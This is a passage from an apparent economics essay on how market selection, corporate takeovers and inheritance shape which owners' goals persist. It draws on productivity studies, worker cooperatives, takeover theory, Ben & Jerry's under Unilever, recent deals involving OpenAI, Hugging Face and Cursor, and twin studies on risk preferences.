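In the 1990s, workers moved towards services with low output per worker, such as shops, so selection between industries was negative. Selection between firms and exit together accounted for 94% of all growth in that period, but only 27% in the 2000s. The drop is less dramatic than it looks. In absolute terms, the two added about 0.5 percentage points a year in the 1990s and 0.6 in the 2000s. Their share fell because firms improved much more from within and new firms contributed more. (The two periods come from separate databases, so the comparison is rough.)

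The length of the period matters even more. When Holm measured 2000 to 2008 as a single step, selection between firms accounted for 28% of productivity growth. When he split the same years into eight one-year steps and added up the results, it accounted for 102%, and the contribution of change within firms became negative. A firm's productivity in 2000 predicts its growth in 2007 poorly, so a single long step misses much of the reallocation. But one-year steps may also overstate selection. If a firm has an unusually good year, hires more people and then returns to normal, the hiring counts as selection and the fall in productivity counts as negative change within the firm.

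His review of earlier studies shows a similar spread. For American manufacturing from 1977 to 1982, one calculation attributed 85% of the growth in labour productivity to selection, but calculations using other measures of productivity or firm size usually attributed only a small share to it. In Denmark, selection was strongest in the slack years from 2000 to 2003 and much weaker in the boom that followed.

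Holm also found that reallocation can be large even though productivity barely predicts which firms grow. Between 2007 and 2010, the correlation between a firm's productivity and its later growth was 0.03, yet selection between firms accounted for 83% of the change in average productivity. This is possible because Danish firms differed enormously in productivity. Similarly, a weak link between owners' goals and growth could still move the average considerably if those goals differed widely.

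### Profit and efficiency

Danish value added is measured in money, so it reflects both how much a firm produces and the price it gets. If one bakery makes 100 loaves per worker and sells them at €2, while another makes 80 and sells them at €3, the first is more efficient but the second earns more per worker. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), separated the effects of output and price in industries with data on both quantities and prices.

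Producers with high physical productivity tended to charge low prices, while those with high revenue per unit of input tended to charge high ones. Earlier studies measured productivity by revenue, which mixed the effects of efficiency and demand. According to Foster and colleagues, this understated how much each matters for survival. Young producers also charge lower prices than established ones, so revenue-based measures understate their efficiency and probably also how much entry contributes to efficiency.

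Markets therefore select on profit, and efficiency is only one source of profit. An owner's expensive goal might survive because customers like it. If Dev's customers pay extra for reeds from his wetland so that he can keep its herons, he can be less efficient than his competitors and just as profitable. A monopoly, a patent or a famous name could protect his goal equally well.

### From profit to growth

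If profit drives selection, profitable firms should expand. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2009) tested this on French and Italian manufacturers in *Corporate performances and market selection*. They found that efficient firms earn more, but neither efficient nor profitable firms grow much faster than others.

They used records of firms with at least 20 employees, from 1989 to 2004 in France and from 1991 to 2004 in Italy, and compared firms within the same narrow industry. For each pair of variables, they calculated an index of how much of the variation in one went with variation in the other. Productivity accounted for a large part of the differences in profitability, with an average index of 0.35 in Italy and 0.42 in France. The averages were only about 0.12 in Italy and 0.13 in France for productivity and sales growth, and 0.10 and 0.07 for profitability and growth.

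Bottazzi and colleagues conclude that productivity explains less than 5% of the variation in growth in most industries, and often less than 3%. These figures may be too low. Their index is the squared slope times the variance of productivity, divided by the variance of growth, so it is already a share of all variation in growth. They treat it as a share of only the variation that their whole model explains, and so scale it down further. Without that extra scaling, productivity explains about 12% on average, which is still not much. When they averaged each firm's results over four or five years, the link between productivity and growth became weaker, and in about half of the industries they could not distinguish it from zero.

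A later study by some of the same economists, *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015), used a method that attributes a larger role to productivity. It examined 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007.

| Median across industries | France | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
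| Share of productivity growth due to reallocation between surviving firms | 10% | −1% | 6% | 9% |
| Share of variation in sales growth explained by productivity | 19% | 18% | 14% | 15% |

The negative German figure means that, in the median industry, workers moved slightly towards less productive firms. Selection was no stronger in Britain and the United States, despite their reputation for freer markets. It was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms than among large ones. The first row omits entry and exit because the researchers could not distinguish them from missing records.

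Changes in productivity account for almost all the explanatory power in the second row. A firm that has just become more productive tends to grow, but years of high productivity give a firm hardly any advantage. This fits poorly with theories of market selection, which predict that the best firms keep outgrowing their rivals. Causation may also run from growth to productivity, since a sudden rush of orders raises both sales and output per worker. Dosi and colleagues think any such bias probably makes productivity look more important than it is.

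Owners' goals could matter most in the weak link between profit and growth. Bottazzi and colleagues attribute this weakness to "large degrees of behavioural freedom", which fits the suggestion by Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe that firms differ in their willingness to reinvest. But the part of growth that profit doesn't explain also includes the effects of everything that nobody measured, such as luck, bank credit and the size of the local market. Dosi and colleagues say that it reflects both firms' strategic freedom and "the sheer ignorance of the researcher".

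None of these datasets records what owners want. Researchers could use the same equations to measure selection on profit retention by replacing productivity with the fraction of profit that each firm retains. But retaining profit is a strategy rather than a goal, and a shareholder who takes large dividends from one company may invest all of them in another.

### Whether firms change or get replaced

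In the records from the four countries, most productivity growth came from changes within firms, not from better firms displacing worse ones. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman had instead expected the most basic features of organisations to change mainly through replacement. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), they argued that organisations have trouble adapting because they have sunk money into equipment, know little about the alternatives, and contain people who would lose from a reorganisation. As a result, they argued, new kinds of organisation tend to replace old ones when conditions change.

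*Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) argues, more surprisingly, that selection itself produces this rigidity. Customers, investors and regulators prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. An organisation achieves this by repeating the same routines every day, and those routines make it hard to change. A major reorganisation exposes it to risks like those of a new firm, even if the new arrangement would eventually be better. Whether a firm is too slow to adapt depends on how fast its environment changes, so a firm that keeps up in a calm industry could fail in a turbulent one.

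Hannan and Freeman distinguished an organisation's outer parts from its core, which consists of its stated goals, forms of authority, basic technology and marketing strategy. They expected inertia mainly in the core, so the productivity figures do not refute their theory. A bakery, for example, can raise its productivity by buying a faster oven without changing its core.

If stated goals are this hard to change, a firm's purpose is transmitted with high fidelity for as long as the firm lasts, and differences in growth between firms have time to select among purposes. But firms have a half-life of ten years, so that time is often short. A firm's stated goals may also differ from the goals its owners use its money to pursue. For example, a newspaper can keep its founder's motto on the front page for a century while ownership passes from a family to a bank and each owner puts the profits to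 a different use.

Much of the inertia that Hannan and Freeman describe comes from human staff. Perfectly obedient AI staff would remove that part, so we could infer even less about a firm's future goals from its history.

### Worker cooperatives

Worker cooperatives provide a more direct test because their legal form is evidence of whose interests they serve. The workers own the firm and elect its managers, so the firm may put secure jobs and good pay ahead of the return on capital. If competition strongly selected against such goals, cooperatives should go out of business sooner than conventional firms.

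Gabriel Burdín tested this in *Are Worker-Managed Firms More Likely to Fail Than Conventional Enterprises?* (2014). He used Uruguayan social security records from January 1997 to July 2009, a period that includes the severe economic crisis of 2002. The records cover every worker-managed firm in the country. After leaving out the smallest firms and allowing for differences in taxes, he found that worker-managed firms had a 29% lower risk of closing at any given time than conventional firms.

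This difference compounds over time. If half of all conventional firms survive for ten years, about 61% of worker-managed firms would do so at the lower risk. After thirty years, 12.5% of conventional firms and 23% of worker-managed firms would remain.

Cooperatives are nevertheless rare almost everywhere. Erik Olsen concluded in *The relative survival of worker cooperatives and barriers to their creation* (2013) that this is because people seldom start them, not because they fail quickly. An entrepreneur who starts a conventional firm can keep most of the gains, but the founder of a cooperative has to share them with everyone who joins. Workers also tend to have little capital, and outside investors may hesitate to finance a firm they cannot control.

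Longer survival alone cannot make up for this because, as with the wetland trusts, it only shifts the ratio to a new level. If people started one cooperative for every 100 conventional firms, the cooperatives' lower risk of closing would eventually raise the ratio to about 1.4 for every 100. For the ratio to rise further, cooperatives would have to grow faster or inspire more imitators. Some may not want to grow, since each new member receives a share of the income and a vote.

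The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of goals. People who found a cooperative despite the obstacles may be unusually committed, and might have kept a conventional firm alive too. Members can also accept lower pay in a bad year, knowing that the savings stay in the firm. This helps a cooperative survive whatever its members ultimately want, and some of them probably want exactly what Ana wants. A cooperative can also change without closing, for example by hiring more and more employees who are not members. A count of survivors would not show that change, which belongs in the transmission term.

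Even with these doubts, the Uruguayan result counts against the strongest claim for market selection. A firm that doesn't put its investors first can survive at least as well as one that does. The same question arises over longer periods for foundation-owned firms, whose charters fix their purposes.

### Recent turnover and the use of AI

New firms disappear faster than listed ones. In the countries with good data, about half of all new firms close within five years, according to Dosi and colleagues. Survival seems to have improved since the middle of the twentieth century. *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022) compares American firms founded between 1947 and 1954 with groups of more than 500,000 companies each that started in 1994 or later, followed up to 2021. The firms from the earlier period disappeared more quickly. But the recent figures come from a LinkedIn article, and the earlier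 ones cover only manufacturing, shops and services, so some of the difference may be due to how the firms were counted.

All of these series end before firms began to use generative AI widely, so they cannot show whether it has changed turnover or reallocation. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and two colleagues used the skills listed on employees' résumés to measure American firms' investment in earlier kinds of AI. Firms that invested more grew faster in sales and employment, mainly because they introduced more new products. The growth was concentrated among firms that were already large. This looks like selection in favour of using AI, a strategy that owners with almost any goal could adopt.

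AI might strengthen selection among firms by widening the differences in their productivity. If the standard deviation of productivity doubled and the slope of growth on productivity stayed the same, the selection term would be four times as large. But if every firm used the same excellent AI, productivity differences could shrink, which would weaken selection.

AI managers might also change how strongly a firm's growth depends on its profitability. In her later work on the growth of firms, Penrose argued that management limits how fast a firm can expand, because new managers need time to learn how the firm works. A firm that grows too quickly loses efficiency, which could partly explain why profitable firms in France and Italy did not grow much faster than others. Copies of an AI manager that already knows the business would remove much of that limit.

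If the limit on management explains most of the weak link between profit and growth, AI could make competition between firms far more selective. If the main explanation is that many owners prefer to spend their profits, better management would not change that preference, and owners who reinvest would pull ahead of the rest more quickly. Researchers cannot tell from existing company records which explanation matters more. They would have to track owners as well as firms and find out what each owner did with the dividends.

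## Takeover studies on the replacement of owners' goals

Nearly half of the listed companies that disappear from the records do so because of a merger or acquisition. The factories and staff may stay the same, but somebody new appoints the managers and can give the company a different purpose.

The legal scholar Henry Manne gave the standard account of this process in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965). He argued that people trade control over companies much as they trade other valuable things. When managers run a company badly, dissatisfied shareholders sell, and the share price falls below what the company could be worth under other managers. As Reason's *In Defense of the Corporate Coup* explains, the low price attracts outsiders who think they could do better. One of them pays a premium over the market price for enough shares to replace the managers, and hopes to profit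 as the company's value rises.

Manne was mainly concerned with inefficient managers, but deliberate restraint can lower a share price just as much as incompetence. Suppose a forestry company would be worth 100 if it felled every profitable tree. Its managers leave the oldest trees standing, so its shares are worth 80 in total. A bidder who doesn't care about old trees offers 90. If he buys the whole company and fells them, he gains 10 and so do the people who sold to him. The company no longer protects old trees, although nobody who wanted to protect them changed their mind.

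The outcome could differ if the founder, Ines, still owns 60% of the company. The bid would pay her 54 for shares worth 48, so she would refuse it if the old trees were worth more than 6 to her.

Like bankruptcy, a takeover threatens only the goals an owner pursues inside the company. An owner who spends dividends on a wetland doesn't lower the share price by doing so, so a bidder has nothing to gain from it.

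### Why shareholders might refuse a good offer

Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, showed that the bid may well fail even without a founder like Ines, although 90 is more than 80. A shareholder with 1% of the company gets 0.9 if she sells. If she keeps her shares and the bid succeeds, they will be worth 1.0 once the new owner has felled the trees. She therefore prefers to wait while others sell, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody sells. The bidder can win only by offering 100, which leaves him no profit on the shares and a loss once he has paid his lawyers.

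A bidder can get around the problem by buying some shares before anyone knows about the bid. If he acquires 10% of the company at the old price, he pays 8 for shares that will be worth 10, so he makes 2 even if he pays full value for the rest. An activist investor with the same 10% who persuades the managers to fell the trees also makes 2, and the other shareholders get the remaining 18 without doing anything. In *Activism and Takeovers*, Burkart and Lee compare the two approaches and describe free-riding as a problem for both.

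Lucian Bebchuk found an exception in *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares*. Grossman and Hart had considered only bids whose outcome everyone can predict. Suppose a bidder promises to buy all the shares offered to him at a price that values the company at 90, and shareholders think he has an even chance of winning control. If the company would be worth 100 if he wins and 80 if he loses, its expected value is 90, so shareholders are equally willing to sell or keep their shares. A bid too low to be certain of success can therefore sometimes succeed.

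Grossman and Hart also analysed rules in a company's charter that let a successful bidder favour shareholders who sold over those who held out. Such rules make takeovers easier, including ones that most shareholders would vote against.

### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) modelled shareholders who care about the harm that their company does. Each shareholder gives this harm a weight between 0 and 1, but only if she feels responsible for it. In the forestry example, suppose that felling the old trees would do 25 worth of harm to people outside the company, and that protecting the trees would cost 20 in lost value. Each shareholder votes as if hers were the deciding vote, so she supports protection if her weight is above 0.8.

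Suppose most shareholders would vote to protect the trees, but the bidder doesn't ask for a vote. He offers 90 and announces that if he gets a majority, he will force the remaining shareholders out at 85. If the bid fails, a shareholder who sold has received the equivalent of 90 and can buy her shares back at 80. If it succeeds, she has 90 instead of 85. Selling is better in both cases, and it barely troubles her conscience because her few shares almost certainly won't decide the outcome. The bidder therefore gets the company and cuts down the trees.

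Hart and Zingales call this pressure on companies "amoral drift". They explain why takeovers don't create equal pressure in the other direction. A bidder who wanted to stop a company from felling old trees would have to pay 100 for a company that would then be worth 80. Everyone who cares about the trees would rather someone else took the loss.

The asymmetry depends on the model's assumption that people want to do the right thing when a decision falls to them, but get no lasting satisfaction from the harm they prevent. Hart and Zingales cite some evidence that people avoid such decisions. In one field experiment, between 10% and 25% of households did not answer the door after a warning that the visitor might be a fundraiser. Dev is different because he wants the wetland itself, not just a clear conscience. Someone who felt that way about old trees might consider 20 a fair price for them.

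The model also assumes that people don't feel responsible for an outcome when their own choice makes no difference to it. An article in ProMarket explains that this assumption fits shareholders who judge an action only by its consequences. A follower of Kant, who asks whether everyone could act the same way, might refuse to sell. AI agents could perhaps make such refusals more effective. If thousands of small shareholders each had an obedient agent, the agents could agree to sell only if most of these shareholders would vote for the bidder's plans.

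Competition between companies can reduce the amount shareholders lose by voting for protection. Suppose that the company sells 10 loads of timber, and that protecting the old trees raises the cost of a load from 5 to 7. At a price of 10, protection lowers profit from 50 to 30. At a price of 6, the company could earn 10 by felling the old trees, and it would close if it protected them. The vote for protection therefore costs shareholders 20 at the higher price but only 10 at the lower one. Hart and Zingales use this kind of reasoning to question the common claim that competition drives out good behaviour, though they leave out employees' wish to keep their jobs. Selection among companies still works against protection, because the company closes if shareholders vote for it at the lower price.

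### Defences against a takeover

American companies now have several ways to stop the forestry bidder. Many are incorporated in Delaware, where court decisions have made it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Companies can also adopt specific defences.

| Defence | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Poison pill | If a bidder buys more than a set percentage, everyone else may buy new shares cheaply, which shrinks his stake | Shareholders can elect directors who remove it |
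| Staggered board | Only some directors, usually a third, face election each year, so a bidder needs two annual meetings to win a majority | The existing directors may want to sell |
| Dual-class shares | The founder's shares carry extra votes | The founder may sell, die or have a change of heart |
| Public-benefit status | Directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit | Shareholders still elect the directors and can vote to drop the status |

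Dual-class shares also make it cheaper for a founder to insist on her goals. If Ines owns only 10% of the forestry company but has most of the votes, rejecting the bid of 90 costs her 1 instead of 6. The other shareholders give up 9 and cannot outvote her, though they may have paid less for their shares because they expected this.

Hart and Zingales doubt that public-benefit status achieves much. Courts rarely overrule directors' business decisions, and a claim that directors had neglected a vague mission would be even harder to prove. Directors who choose their own successors can preserve a purpose better, but they can also keep incompetent managers in place. Hart and Zingales prefer regular votes on company policy, because a majority can then move a company in either direction. In *The New Corporate Governance*, they observe that shareholders increasingly push for environmental and social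 measures, some of which may reduce a company's market value.

These defences protect whoever has the votes, whatever that person wants. Ana could use dual-class shares to stop others from making her company more generous, just as Ines uses them to save trees.

### What changes under new owners

Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers (1988) argued in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* that part of a bidder's profit may come from breaking promises. Young employees may accept modest pay because they trust the managers to keep them on when they are older, although no contract requires it. A new owner, who never made that promise, can profit by breaking it. After Carl Icahn took over the airline TWA in the 1980s, unions accepted large wage cuts. Shleifer and Summers estimated that the cuts were worth about one and a half times the premium Icahn had paid to shareholders.

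TWA may have been an unusual case. Joshua Rosett (1990), in *Do Union Wealth Concessions Explain Takeover Premiums?*, examined union contracts at many companies and found that workers' losses could explain only a small part of the premiums. With perfectly obedient AI staff, bidders would have fewer promises to workers to break and would lose this source of profit.

In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied the opposite situation, in which managers suddenly have less reason to fear a takeover. In the 1980s and early 1990s, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. The laws applied to companies incorporated in a state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare factories in the same local economy whose parent companies came under different laws.

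After the laws passed, companies protected from takeover paid their workers more, especially office staff. An earlier study by the same economists put the rise at 1% to 2%. The companies closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. Managers with less fear of a takeover seem to have preferred an easier life to expanding their companies. This is fairly direct evidence that the threat of takeover discourages goals that slow growth, although these goals belonged more to managers than to owners.

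Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan doubt this interpretation in *The Law and Finance of Antitakeover Statutes* (2016). They point out that companies could already protect themselves with a poison pill, so the laws should have changed very little. If they are right, something else probably caused at least part of the difference between the two groups of companies.

Purchases by private equity funds, which buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually resell them within several years, are a clearer case of a change in owners' goals. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied such purchases of American nursing homes. Simply comparing death rates would be misleading, because the homes took in healthier patients after the purchase. The researchers therefore used patients' distance from the homes, since people tend to choose one nearby.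 Whether someone lives closer to a home owned by private equity or to another one presumably has little to do with how ill they are.

Private equity ownership raised patients' mortality by an estimated 11%. The homes also employed fewer nurses and complied less well with standards of care. The mortality estimate applies only to patients whose choice of home depended on distance. Most American nursing homes were already run for profit, so the purchases show what happens when owners pursue profit harder, which is a smaller change than replacing a charity with a company.

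The same goal can also lead to different behaviour in different markets. In *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition*, Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that nursing homes bought by private equity tended to add staff where they had many competitors and cut staff where they had few. If families can easily go elsewhere, an owner who wants only profit may have to provide better care.

### Who gains from a takeover

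If takeovers selected strongly for owners who use resources well, buyers should gain from them. Michael Jensen and Richard Ruback (1983) reviewed the early evidence in *The Market for Corporate Control*. They found that shareholders of companies that received a successful takeover bid gained about 30% on average, while the bidders' shareholders gained only about 4%, and roughly nothing in negotiated mergers.

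Later results were worse. In *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (2005), Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz measured how buyers' share prices moved when they announced a purchase. From 1998 to 2001, the buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion, or 12 cents for every dollar spent on the purchases. A few huge purchases by companies with extremely high share prices caused the loss, and without them the shareholders would have gained overall.

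Share prices on the day of an announcement can be wrong, and may also reflect other news about the buyer. *Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2018) uses a better comparison, between the winners and losers of close contests in which two or more bidders sought the same company. Their shares had moved together for three years before the purchase, but the losers' shares outperformed the winners' by 24% over the next three years.

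Manne's theory also predicts that the threat of a takeover disciplines bad managers. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?* reviews a broad range of research and concludes that hostile takeovers bring no meaningful benefits of this kind. Bertrand and Mullainathan's results do not support a conclusion that strong, since productivity fell when the threat weakened.

Selection among owners depends heavily on how the gains are divided. In the forestry example, the shareholders who sold now have 90 instead of 80, so their fitness over the period is 1.125. If the bidder started with 200, he now has 210, and his fitness is 1.05. The company's goal has disappeared, but the wealth of the people who would have voted for it has grown faster than that of the bidder who ended it. They could spend the money on a new forest, but it would not have old trees.

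A bidder who pays 105 for a company worth 100 loses 5. An owner who wants to control as many companies as possible might overpay repeatedly, and he would control more companies while his share of all wealth shrank. Takeovers can therefore change what companies do without making the buyers' goals more common among owners.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Sellers sometimes try to protect a company's mission through the contract of sale. The American ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's did so in 2000, when the consumer goods company Unilever bought it for $326 million. In *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's*, Antony Page and Robert Katz (2012) argue that the board could have refused to sell, although many people concluded at the time that the law had forced the directors to accept the best offer. The company had shares with extra votes and a staggered board, and state law let its directors consider more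 than the price.

The contract set up an independent board inside the new subsidiary, responsible for its social mission and brand integrity. Unilever took charge of finances and operations. The arrangement lasted two decades, during which Ben & Jerry's continued to campaign on political issues.

In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territories. The following year, its parent company, Unilever, sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling there. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued, but a judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled in late 2022. The board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of preventing it from speaking out about the war in Gaza. It later accused Unilever of removing the subsidiary's chief executive for his activism. Unilever denied wrongdoing.

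Jerry Greenfield, one of the two founders of Ben & Jerry's, resigned in September 2025 and said the company had lost its independence. That December, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as a new listed company, Magnum, so control of Ben & Jerry's passed to an owner that had not negotiated the original contract.

The contract worked as long as the mission cost Unilever little. When the two sides disagreed over something important, the board had a right to protect the mission, but Unilever owned the assets and could sell them before a court decided who was right. It is hard to say how the takeover would have turned out without the contract, though Unilever would probably have had less reason to tolerate the campaigns for twenty years.

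### Three AI companies

In February 2025, investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets controlled by OpenAI's nonprofit parent. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer within days. The investors could not have succeeded with the forestry bidder's method, because OpenAI had no dispersed shareholders with the power to hand over control.

OpenAI's need for money had a greater effect than the bid. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but could halve the amount if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, which turned its business into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. It therefore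 kept control, but accepted terms that gave investors more of any future growth. In the Price equation, such a change within an existing holder belongs in the transmission term.

In late 2025, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, refused a $500 million investment from the chipmaker Nvidia because it did not want any single investor to have enough power to sway its decisions. Observer's *Why Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue Turned Down Half a Billion Dollars* reports that the offer valued the company at $7 billion. Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official* that Delangue had also called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. In September 2026, however, he agreed to sell the whole company to Nvidia for $12.93 billion.

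Hugging Face had been paying for its growth from revenue, so it was not running out of money. In Observer's *Why Clément Delangue Sold Hugging Face to Nvidia After Turning It Down* (2026), Delangue says open-source AI had reached a turning point and needed "more resources, more scale, more visibility". He wants to increase the number of users from 18 million to 100 million, according to Fortune (2026). An analyst in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) also thought the company probably needed an owner with more money. Perhaps Delangue's goal stayed the same and he now saw Nvidia as the best way to achieve it. But a founder who sold because the price was much better, or because he had grown tired of the job, could give the same explanation.

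Nvidia's reasons for buying Hugging Face are easier to understand. Some of its largest customers are designing their own chips, and Fortune reports that Nvidia sees open models as an important source of future revenue. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, calculates that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue and adds that many developers use the site because it also works with competitors' chips. That neutrality is therefore part of what Nvidia is paying for, and Nvidia could lose users by abandoning it.

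Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to all models and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips. The announcement doesn't provide for a separate board to enforce these promises, like the one Ben & Jerry's had. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. In early December 2026, the deal had not yet closed and was expected to do so in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

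The sale of Cursor, which makes an AI assistant for programmers, fits even less well with the idea that fast-growing companies take over slow ones. Cursor's annual recurring revenue grew from $100 million in early 2025 to more than $2 billion a year later, according to Techzine's *SpaceX acquires Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). By the end of April 2026 it had reached $3 billion. The buyer, Musk's rocket and AI company SpaceX, lost $4.94 billion in 2025, and its AI division was behind its rivals in programming tools.

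SpaceX had chips and access to capital, while Cursor had said that a shortage of computing power was holding back the training of its own models. Cursor also depended on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were competing with it for the same customers. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) suggests that this competition made a rich owner more attractive. SpaceX paid the $60 billion in its own shares. Investors valued SpaceX at more than $2 trillion, so the price was at most about 3% of its value. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the purchase took effect on 14 August 2026.

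Cursor's founders became billionaires and hold shares in SpaceX, a much larger company, so their fortunes may keep growing. But they lost the final say over what Cursor is for to whoever has the most votes at SpaceX, where Musk has long held a large majority.

### Growth, finance and votes

A bidder can take over a company only if he can raise the money and the people with the votes agree to sell. Suppose Ana could make the forestry company worth 100 but can borrow only 70. A rival would make it worth only 85, but investors have overvalued his shares, so he can win by using them to offer 95. Something similar may have happened in many of the purchases from 1998 to 2001, when companies with extremely high share prices made the most damaging deals.

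Access to finance depends partly on expected growth, because investors prefer companies that they expect to grow. OpenAI removed its cap on returns under pressure of this kind from investors, without any change of owner. But investors' expectations can be wrong for years, and a company can also raise money because its owner is famous or already rich. Investors therefore favour goals that look profitable to them, which don't always produce the fastest growth.

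The founders of Google and Meta, two of the largest owners of AI chips, have shares with extra votes, so no bidder can take over either company and replace their goals without their consent. Takeovers are much more likely to affect smaller companies, especially those that need computing power from the larger ones. When a larger company buys one of these, its owners gain control of the smaller company's purpose, even though their own goals have not had to survive the threat of a takeover.

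The evidence supports a limited form of selection for growth through takeovers. Restraint is vulnerable when it lowers the share price, many small shareholders own the company, and the board has no effective defence. A few rich owners with secure voting control face little of this pressure and can keep even an expensive goal for life. After they die, the goal's survival depends on who inherits their votes.

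## Family studies on heirs and their goals

The founders of Google and Meta will eventually leave their votes to somebody else, just as Ana will leave her capital. How much their deaths matter for selection depends on how closely their heirs' goals resemble theirs. Researchers who study families rarely ask about ultimate goals, but economists have measured related attitudes, such as willingness to take risks, in parents and their children.

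### How closely children resemble their parents

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2008), in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes*, used a German survey in which interviewers question each adult in a household separately. They had answers from 3,751 children, aged 25 on average, and both parents of each. In one question, people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In an earlier experiment with 450 Germans, these ratings had predicted how people chose between a lottery and a safe payment.

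When one parent was a standard deviation more willing to take risks than average, the child was about 0.16 standard deviations more willing, with the other parent's attitude held fixed. The figure was about the same for mothers and fathers, so a child with two such parents was about 0.32 standard deviations more willing. Spouses tend to be alike, even when newly married, so the figure for one parent rises by about half, to roughly 0.24, if the calculation ignores the other.

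Parents who were more cautious with money than when driving tended to have children who were too. Parents and children also resembled each other in how much they trusted other people, and the mother's attitude mattered more than the father's. Firstborn children resembled their parents in risk attitudes more than younger siblings did. Attitudes in the surrounding region also predicted the child's attitude, even among children with similar parents.

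### What twin studies can separate

Parents and children might be alike because of their genes or because of upbringing. Twin studies try to separate the two. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins must come from genes:

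share due to genes = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

Suppose the correlation is 0.40 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Genes then explain 30% of the differences between people, and shared upbringing explains 10%. The other 60% comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error.

Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking*, estimated that genes explain about 20% of the differences among people in giving and risk taking in experiments. Giving is closer to an ultimate goal than risk taking is, because it shows what people want done with money.

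Newer evidence suggests that genes explain a somewhat larger share of the differences in risk aversion. In *The Heritability of Economic Preferences*, Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo (2023) pooled earlier twin studies and put the genetic share at 25%, with little sign that shared upbringing mattered. They then paid 560 pairs of Australian twins according to their choices between lotteries and safe payments. Using a model that separates real differences from mistakes, they attributed 36–48% of the differences in risk aversion to genes and 8–15% to shared upbringing. But the estimates varied a lot with the choice of model, and in some models genes had almost no influence.

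Patience probably matters more than attitude to risk for an owner who reinvests everything. In Kettlewell and colleagues' preferred model, genes explained none of the differences in patience, while shared upbringing explained 33%. The result is fragile, because the estimated influence shifted from upbringing to genes when they left out an adjustment for risk aversion. If it holds, parents have more influence over their children's patience than over their attitude to risk.

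A parent passes on half of their genes to each child. If genes explain 25% of the differences in a trait, they therefore produce a correlation of only about 0.125 between one parent and a child, or 0.24 if they explain 48%. These correlations fit the German survey's results on risk fairly well.

The twin method assumes that identical and fraternal twins grow up in equally similar surroundings. The identical twins in the Australian sample had lived together two years longer than the fraternal twins, although this seemed to make little difference to their choices. The method also describes only existing families and habits, so it cannot predict what would happen if rich parents tried much harder to shape their children.

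### How little change inheritance can accumulate

In the earlier model of repeated successions, the lasting change in the average trait is at most r × S/(1 − r), where r is the transmission fidelity and S is the change that differences in growth produce in one generation. The German figures give these limits.

| Parents | Fidelity r | Limit after successions |
|---|---|---|
| Owner with an average spouse | 0.16 | 0.19 S |
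| Owner with a typically similar spouse | 0.24 | 0.32 S |
| Two parents who differ equally from the average | 0.32 | 0.47 S |
| Owner with a typically similar spouse, corrected for noise | 0.40 | 0.67 S |

The last row uses an estimate, cited by Kettlewell and colleagues, that about 40% of the variation in experimental measures of risk preference is noise. If the German answers were equally noisy in both generations, the true correlation would be 0.24/0.6, or 0.40, rather than the measured 0.24. Even then, at most two thirds of the change that selection produces in a single generation survives a succession.

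Greta reinvested 90% of her return when the average was 43%. With a fidelity of 0.24, her heir would reinvest about 54%. In that example, the average would fall to about 37% after her death, even though her fortune had grown faster.

These limits assume that parents pass on goals about as faithfully as risk attitudes, that rich families resemble ordinary German ones, and that heirs revert towards the habits of the general population. The regional effect in the German survey suggests that heirs raised among other rich families might not revert in this way.

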